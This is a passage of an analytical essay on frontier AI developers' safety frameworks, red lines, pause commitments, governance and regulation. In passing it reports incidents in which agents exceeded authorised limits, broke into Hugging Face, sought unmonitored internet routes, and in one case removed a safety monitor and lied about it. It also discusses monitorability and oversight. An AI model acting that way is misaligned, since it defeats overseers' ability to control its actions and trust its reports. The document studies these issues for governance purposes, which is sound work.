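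The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI cites the need for more time to meet its safety standards as a reason for holding such models back. Withholding the model was sensible, but outsiders can't tell how close it came to passing, or what result would have been good enough.

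The decisions that followed incidents have a common cause, which is that capability thresholds concern what a model can do, while the trouble in July and September came from what agents did. A framework could also include thresholds for behaviour. For example, unauthorised access to an outside system could automatically halt all similar work until investigators have found the cause. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a small commitment of this kind, though it covers only the activity that raised the alarm and not the company's wider training programme.

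Conditions for restarting matter as much as conditions for stopping. Before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, OpenAI repaired them, and work resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could exploit one with more effort. OpenAI also told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but as of October neither had verified this.

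### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's earlier policy was more specific about stopping than its current one. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could first use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or answering questions on one subject with a weaker model. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place.

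Version 3 replaced this with public plans and reports. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists plans for security and other protections, which Anthropic calls public goals, not "hard commitments". Risk Reports explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. For the most advanced research models, the 2025 policy required security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves. Version 3 makes that level of security a recommendation for the whole industry.

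Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If a single competitor introduces a better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but might not delay. thezvi points out that these promises leave out the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its commitments don't cover.

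The main reason for the change was the collective action problem described in the first section. Williams and Freund report a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive protections or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. The incentive is real, though OpenAI declared Astra Critical despite the cost.

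thezvi's main complaint is that Anthropic no longer has a gate that a model must pass before release. He also worries that the company will lose the practical ability to pause. The 2025 policy called for procedures and exercises for stopping training, and he finds no replacement for them. That seems a needless loss, because a company can rehearse a pause without promising one.

Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI were critical at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports for covering models used only inside the company. But they concede that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying release won't get the same reaction.

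### When a competitor is less careful

The old promise was never unconditional. Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards, or accept more risk, because of what others have released:

| Framework | When the clause applies | Conditions or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions |
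| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No trigger needed, since the strongest measures are only recommendations | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
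| OpenAI, version 2 | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Equally capable public models have few protections | Google DeepMind takes this into account when it decides whether to accept a risk of misuse |

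Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, but now begins with weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

Critics argue that such clauses make the red line meaningless. If a developer can relax its red line once another developer crosses it, the least careful developer sets the pace. Anthropic fears the same result if it pauses alone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer does little to limit how far its safeguards can drop, because if the other developer has none, almost any safeguard would satisfy the promise.

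Defenders reply that a lone pause changes little, because if a gang can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a company that refuses mainly loses customers and influence. The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop long enough to fix a particular problem. But they lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI still released Astra in September, so they don't settle whether a lone pause changes much. Nobody has yet tried pausing for a year while competitors carry on.

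The argument that a pause does little good if competitors continue is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can switch to another model. It is also fairly strong for a race to automate AI research, since one company's pause wouldn't stop the others. It is much weaker for accidents during testing and internal use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, stopping the work would have prevented the breach whatever other companies did. Developers could therefore limit their competitor clauses to misuse and keep an unconditional promise to stop when they can't contain their own models.

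## Who decides, who checks and how lines are changed

OpenAI restricted work on Astra the day after it concluded that the model might have reached Critical. Someone needed the authority to reach that conclusion and act on it, and a framework should name that person in advance.

Suppose a model succeeds in eight of 20 runs on the practice networks, which puts it just over the pass mark, and the head of the product team thinks the networks were too easy. The framework should already have given out five jobs:

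- The risk owner answers for keeping the risk from cyberattacks within the limit.
- The testers run the evaluation and write down the result.
- One person or committee declares whether the model has crossed the threshold.
- Somebody more senior can overrule that declaration.
- Somebody outside this chain of command hears from staff who think the decision was wrong.

One person can hold more than one of these jobs, but some combinations are dangerous. If the product head also declares the result, they will probably side with the doubts about the practice networks. The power to overrule also works better if it makes safeguards easier to add than to remove. An executive could add safeguards that the testers hadn't asked for, but would need the board's agreement to remove any.

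### How three developers divide the work

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, can therefore overrule the safety experts, and the committee is the main internal check on it. In a looser account of its process from November, OpenAI says only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the group never sees.

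OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for a written justification whenever the company accepts a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is useful because a later reader can check whether those conditions have occurred.

It is less clear who does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whether the Head of Preparedness still has a team matters because the governance framework gives that person the right to propose changes to its text.

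Anthropic's 2025 policy gave much of the responsibility to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the executives, and the Trust can appoint some of the board's members. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. This matters because a reviewer chosen by the company alone has a reason to please it. But unless the policy already requires a review, the Trust has to request one. The company must also brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can only ask good questions if those briefings are candid.

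Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, when a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan went to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council. A council brings in more expertise than a single officer, but holding one person responsible for its decisions is harder.

Anthropic is unusual in having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave it 75% on this criterion. G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in a bank would check that staff had followed the rules.

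#### Dissent

Employees often know about a problem before the board does. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting violations and protecting the people who report them. The update added more ways to report, and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could matter most, because an engineer who is unsure whether a skipped test broke the policy may not want to accuse anyone.

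Anthropic also reported lapses of its own in its 2024 review. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The missing techniques were the more serious lapse, because leaving them out could have made a model look weaker than it was. Anthropic, rather than an outside reviewer, judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

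### Assessors inside the company

In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations as embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will run the pilot on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

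Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

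OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, which may be enough to investigate a technical question. But an employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to approach assessors who must first inform the company, so OpenAI still needs a separate channel for dissent.

### What the document should contain

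A developer without a framework can use METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Union's code of practice. METR doesn't claim that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level. It is most useful as a list of the decisions a framework has to include.

The template covers responsibility for oversight, risk ownership, support and assurance. In the example above, the board would provide oversight, the risk owner would be responsible for the cyber risk, the testers would support the risk owner, and an auditor would check that they had all followed the document. The template also has sections on resources, risk culture, readiness for serious incidents, record keeping and what the company will publish.

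Two of its requirements make it harder to move a line quietly. The developer must always define at least one risk tier beyond what its models can do now and estimate when its models will reach the higher tiers. A company that wrote in January that it expected to reach the next tier in about a year would find it hard to redefine that tier in November without explaining why.

METR also asks for light tests at specific moments, including before new teams get access to a model and before the model receives new tools. The developer has to justify its choice of moments. The August 2025 version of the template required a yearly reassessment of the framework, and the November version added a changelog and risk reports on internal use.

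### Why developers move their lines

A threshold may need revising because analysts learn that attackers struggle with a different step from the one they had assumed, or because readers find that its wording is ambiguous. A framework that never changed would soon contain tests that every model passes.

The bad reason is that a model has reached the line and the company doesn't want to do what it promised. The good and bad reasons often arise at the same time, because a company learns most about a threshold's faults when a model gets close to it. Nobody had much reason to argue about what "doubling the rate of progress" meant while models could barely write code. Suspicious timing is therefore a reason to look harder at a revision, but it doesn't show that the motive was bad.

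Anthropic's recent history contains several kinds of revision:

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Replaced fixed commitments with roadmaps, Risk Reports and recommendations for the industry | Looser on stopping, more open about risk |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and that the company may pause whenever it sees fit | Clearer; little change in substance |
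| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Gave the Trust its powers over outside review | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and refined how the company updates its risk findings for individual models between reports | Probably a higher threshold |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Latest version; that month Anthropic also settled how to count progress during a chip shortage | Easier to check, but excludes one case of heavy dependence on AI |

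Version 2.2 is the most awkward of these. Anthropic called it a minor revision to a footnote. The earlier security requirement excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic released its first model under the ASL-3 standard. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, since it is very hard to stop skilled employees from stealing something they work on. But Anthropic narrowed its security promise just as it began to apply, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the original one.

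The timing of version 3.0 also raises questions. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automated research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy and dropped its earlier commitment to pause, as the last section described. In its favour, Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it published the first of these reports on 10 February.

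Versions 3.1 and 3.2 look much more like ordinary maintenance. Version 3.1 removed an ambiguity that readers had pointed out, and 3.2 reduced the company's power. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, which show every changed word but not whether a particular model would now be judged differently.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It explained that its models had outgrown the old text, which is plausible. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke into Hugging Face.

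As of December 2026, OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new text. On 28 September, it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new practices, and its *Safety* page lists no such framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. It is therefore unclear whether the High and Critical thresholds will change.

OpenAI has changed its practice before updating its main framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. Both positions are stricter than before, but a company can drop a practice described in a blog post more easily than a rule in its main framework.

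The new version will need to fix existing weaknesses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 text better organised than the original, but objected that it didn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. A rewrite that added safeguards without specifying this would still let the company decide what is sufficient.

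OpenAI got the order right by rating Astra Critical under the old definition on 1 September, before publishing a new one. If it had changed the definition first, nobody could have known whether the change had kept Astra from being rated Critical.

### Checks on a revision

That order could become a rule that a developer must judge any model already in training under the version of its framework in force when training began. The developer could adopt a better threshold for the next model, but couldn't use it to approve the current one.

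Publishing proposed changes 60 days before they take effect would also help, because critics would have time to object. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a published changelog with reasons for material changes, but allows it to appear up to 30 days after the update. By then the company could have released a model under the new rules. The notice period should apply only to changes that loosen the rules, so that stricter rules can take effect immediately.

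Companies and their critics will disagree about which changes loosen a threshold. A developer could settle many of these disagreements by applying the old and new thresholds to its last five models, and to any model now in testing, and publishing both sets of results. If a model is above the old threshold but below the new one, the threshold has been loosened, however the company describes the change. The comparison would be harder where a threshold depends on judgement, but even two differing opinions about the same model would be informative.

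Outside approval is the strongest check and the hardest to arrange. OpenAI presents material changes to its governance framework to a board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's consent. A trust, a regulator or a panel of outside experts could have the power to veto changes that loosen thresholds. The approver would need enough technical help to understand the change and protection from being removed for rejecting it. If a revision relies on secret evidence about weapons, the approver could review the evidence and publish only its decision.

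Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. They argue that without changelogs and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Version 2.2 had a changelog, but that alone wouldn't have shown outsiders which kind of change it was.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under four headings. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion.

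| Heading | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The published ceilings are consistent with equal weights for the four headings, because the average of 47, 39, 54 and 75 is 53.75. The choice of weights can change a ranking. With equal weights, a hypothetical company with 60% for governance and 10% for each of the other headings would score 22.5%, behind a company with 25% for all four. If governance counted for 40% and each of the others for 20%, the first company would lead with 30%.

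The large gap for governance is encouraging because a company with a typical score could triple or quadruple it by copying what its competitors have already written. Risk analysis is harder to improve, since even the best practices combined score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

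One objection is that these scores measure the quality of documents rather than conduct. A company could improve its score by hiring a good writer, and a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The July breach shows what such a score can miss, because the failure lay in which training runs OpenAI chose to monitor.

Stelling and colleagues accept this limitation and list it first among their study's limitations. They argue that laws increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account, so it is worth knowing what the documents commit a company to do. They also publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, which lets a company dispute a particular judgement. This is a good defence of the exercise, provided nobody reads Anthropic's 34% as a measure of how safe the company is. The score also covers Anthropic's policy before version 3.0, so it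 can't show whether that rewrite made the document better or worse.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers safety practices beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition with 33 indicators in six areas, and say their own work is narrower but more detailed. A broader index can credit companies for good work they never promised to do. But much of that work happens in private, so its raters also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

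## Lines set by law and by agreement between developers or states

A developer that writes its own framework also chooses how much risk everyone else bears. It keeps the revenue from a risky release, but most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

Suppose a release would earn a company $5 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing society $10 trillion. The company is worth $1 trillion, which is the most it can lose. If it considers only its own gains and losses, the release is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5%. If it counts everyone's losses, leaving aside the benefits to users, the chance must be below 0.05%. So even if the company estimated the risk honestly, the limit it set from its own interests would be ten times too high. Making it pay for the damage wouldn't fully correct this, because it can't pay more than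 it owns.

A company that stops at a red line alone loses ground to its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Developers could agree on a shared line, but competition law limits agreements between rivals. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

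### What the law fixes and what it leaves to the developer

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and companies that don't sign it must show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.

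The safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI must therefore include manipulation in its European risk assessments, even though it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

For each risk, the signatory writes acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These must include measurable tiers and a safety margin to allow for mistakes in the risk assessment and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model. But the signatory still decides where each tier begins and how wide the margin is.

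California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, leaves even more to the developer. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it. If they materially change it, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons.

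To count as a catastrophe under California law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's criteria for severe harm start at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 100 people would meet California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. The law doesn't specify which model abilities create such a risk or what probability is too high.

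The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Anthropic backed both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes all three as transparency bills. Such laws require a company to disclose its red lines but let the company decide where to set them.

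| Rule | Who sets the threshold | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, for four named risks | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | The developer, for catastrophes of a size the law defines | Publishing a framework and following it |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, since the amendments | Publishing a framework, following it and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours |
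| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, if it works like the other transparency bills | Disclosure |

#### Enforcing a company's own promises

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". Keeping them separate may be sensible legal caution, but it makes it less likely that a regulator could enforce the more ambitious promises.

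Whether a developer has violated SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework, and because the developer wrote the framework, it may have the best claim to know what that wording means. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't required in this case.

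As of December 2026, there has been little time to see how strict these laws are in practice. In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The possible penalties also differ greatly. California's $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

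#### Should the law set the thresholds itself?

Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that policymakers didn't have to choose between detailed regulation and waiting for risk management to mature, because they could encourage companies to develop their methods quickly and keep revising them. It suggested that critics should focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

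That was good advice when most companies had just begun to write frameworks, and it still applies when nobody knows where to set the line. A legislature that had written a capture-the-flag score into law in 2024 would now be enforcing a test that is too easy for the newest models. But this is a better argument for flexible tests than for letting each company choose how much risk is acceptable. A law could set the acceptable level of risk and let an agency update the tests.

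In June 2026 Anthropic proposed US federal rules that go beyond transparency. They would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside testers would examine these developers' models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could accelerate those risks. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic also wanted the agency to review the coverage criteria every year and eventually base them on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

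### China's warning and emergency systems

China's leaders have described AI safety in terms that resemble disaster management. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. A national AI safety governance framework, updated that September, recommends ways to classify and manage risks, including loss of control, but isn't binding. China's binding rules for chatbots focus on services offered to the public, whose providers may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

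Company thresholds could fit this approach well. If a model crossed a yellow line like the one in the Shanghai framework, the developer would warn a named authority, and crossing a red line would trigger the emergency plan. The yellow line would be a useful addition because a test result can be enough to prompt a warning, whereas an emergency plan usually begins with an incident.

The government would first have to decide who receives the warning, how quickly they must respond, whether they can order a company to stop training, and whether the thresholds apply to models used only inside a company. The Shanghai framework is a voluntary guide for developers, so it doesn't settle these matters for the state.

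### International red lines

In March 2024, leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines. They wanted to rule out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, independently carry out serious cyberattacks, or consistently deceive their creators. The statement was evidence that scientists from rival countries could agree on which outcomes to prevent. It gave no test scores, so two governments could endorse it and still disagree about whether a particular model crosses a line.

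Two months later in Seoul, companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This moved the red line from scientists' principles into company documents, but each company set its own. Governments at the same summit planned to work on shared thresholds before the next one, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris summit ended without any.

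More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcing them. With less than a month left, governments don't seem to have reached such an agreement.

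The United States and China have announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, and American developers have signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work on safety standards. Neither of these smaller steps prohibits the development of any specific AI capability.

Much of the difficulty is political. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global AI governance. Amodei's plan combines cooperation on safety with limits on China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese officials have some reason to doubt that it would treat the United States and China equally.

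Verification is also difficult. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from superintelligence, propose a coalition led by the United States and China whose members would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Inspectors could probably check the scale of training more easily than a model's abilities, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But a limit on computing power gradually becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

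The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. It defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified capability level. A country could adopt a pacing rule without waiting for a treaty, but it would still have to choose the capability level and how to measure it.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

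On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei published proposals within hours of each other. OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and developers would need sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold.

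Most of the frameworks' thresholds concern a particular danger, such as hacking or weapons. OpenAI would instead base shared thresholds on perplexity, a general measure it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", and use other evaluations alongside it.

#### What perplexity measures

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text and code. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it does this on text that it didn't see in training. If the model gives the *n* correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then:

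perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here are two invented models predicting the same two tokens:

| | Probability of the first correct token | Probability of the second | Perplexity | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Stronger model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.69 |

On average, the weaker model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens, and the stronger model's to a choice between two. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called cross-entropy loss. Lower is better.

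OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's log-perplexity figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On OpenAI's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Newer models are below 0.8, the range in which OpenAI has seen what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. When the company switched to a model at about 0.76, it began to get answers to open mathematical problems it had been giving its models for over a year.

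#### The case for a general measure

A threshold for a specific danger, such as hacking, protects people only if somebody has already identified that danger. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A general limit would apply even if nobody had identified these abilities, so it might cover gaps in developers' lists of risks.

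Perplexity also avoids some of the problems with capability tests. Developers can track it during training, without skilled testers to draw out the model's best performance. It reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. This is why a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers it a better basis for pacing than computing power alone. His colleague Ajeya Cotra calls it a natural metric for many possible pacing rules.

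#### The objections

The most serious objection to a perplexity limit comes from OpenAI's own data. thezvi (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) points out that the perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might have missed nearly all of that progress. A developer that reached the limit today could stop improving its model's predictions and put its effort into reinforcement learning.

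Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.89. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. Measuring the loss per character would correct for the difference in tokenization, but companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

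InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Pachocki acknowledges most of these weaknesses and adds that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks and that nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

It is also unclear how perplexity would show how smart a model is "relative to people", because people don't normally assign probabilities to tokens and the scale therefore has no obvious human level. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, which is a good argument for a general limit but also means that nobody can yet justify one number over another.

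Perplexity therefore seems better suited to an alert threshold than to a red line. A set drop in perplexity since a developer's last full assessment could trigger new tests in every domain and a search for unexpected abilities. This would only require comparing a company's own models with each other, which thezvi considers the most important use at first. Developers would still need to test finished models to catch progress that perplexity misses.

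#### Monitorability as the first test

OpenAI thinks the requirements for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people and automated systems can tell what a model is doing. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. Pachocki suggests that developers stay within a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to these monitors.

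In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark. A rule could bar a developer from training a model below 0.70 until its monitors catch at least 95 of 100 violations that testers have instructed a model to commit and hide. These numbers are invented, and the test would cover only the kinds of violation testers had thought of. But monitorability is a good first requirement, because most other safeguards against a misbehaving model depend on noticing the misbehaviour.

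The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Sam Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements, which would apply only to frontier developers:

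- Developers would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successor.
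- Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law he proposes would cover harm before release and take the final decision away from the company. US states could set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued for negligence.

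| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the threshold | Perplexity, with other evaluations | Capabilities, at levels set by a qualified agency |
| What a developer must show | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability | Safety and security that match the model's abilities |
| Who could stop a developer | Left open | Government regulators |
| Level of the threshold | None proposed | None proposed |

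Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to a general measure such as perplexity, though thezvi criticises the company for not naming a concrete alternative. The preference is sound because a regulator who blocks a model will have to explain the danger, and "it can break into hospital networks" is a much better explanation than "its loss is 0.69". But Anthropic abandoned preset capability levels in its own policy because it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed them. A government agency would have the same difficulty, though it would have less reason to settle doubtful cases in the company's favour.

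#### A speed limit on self-improvement

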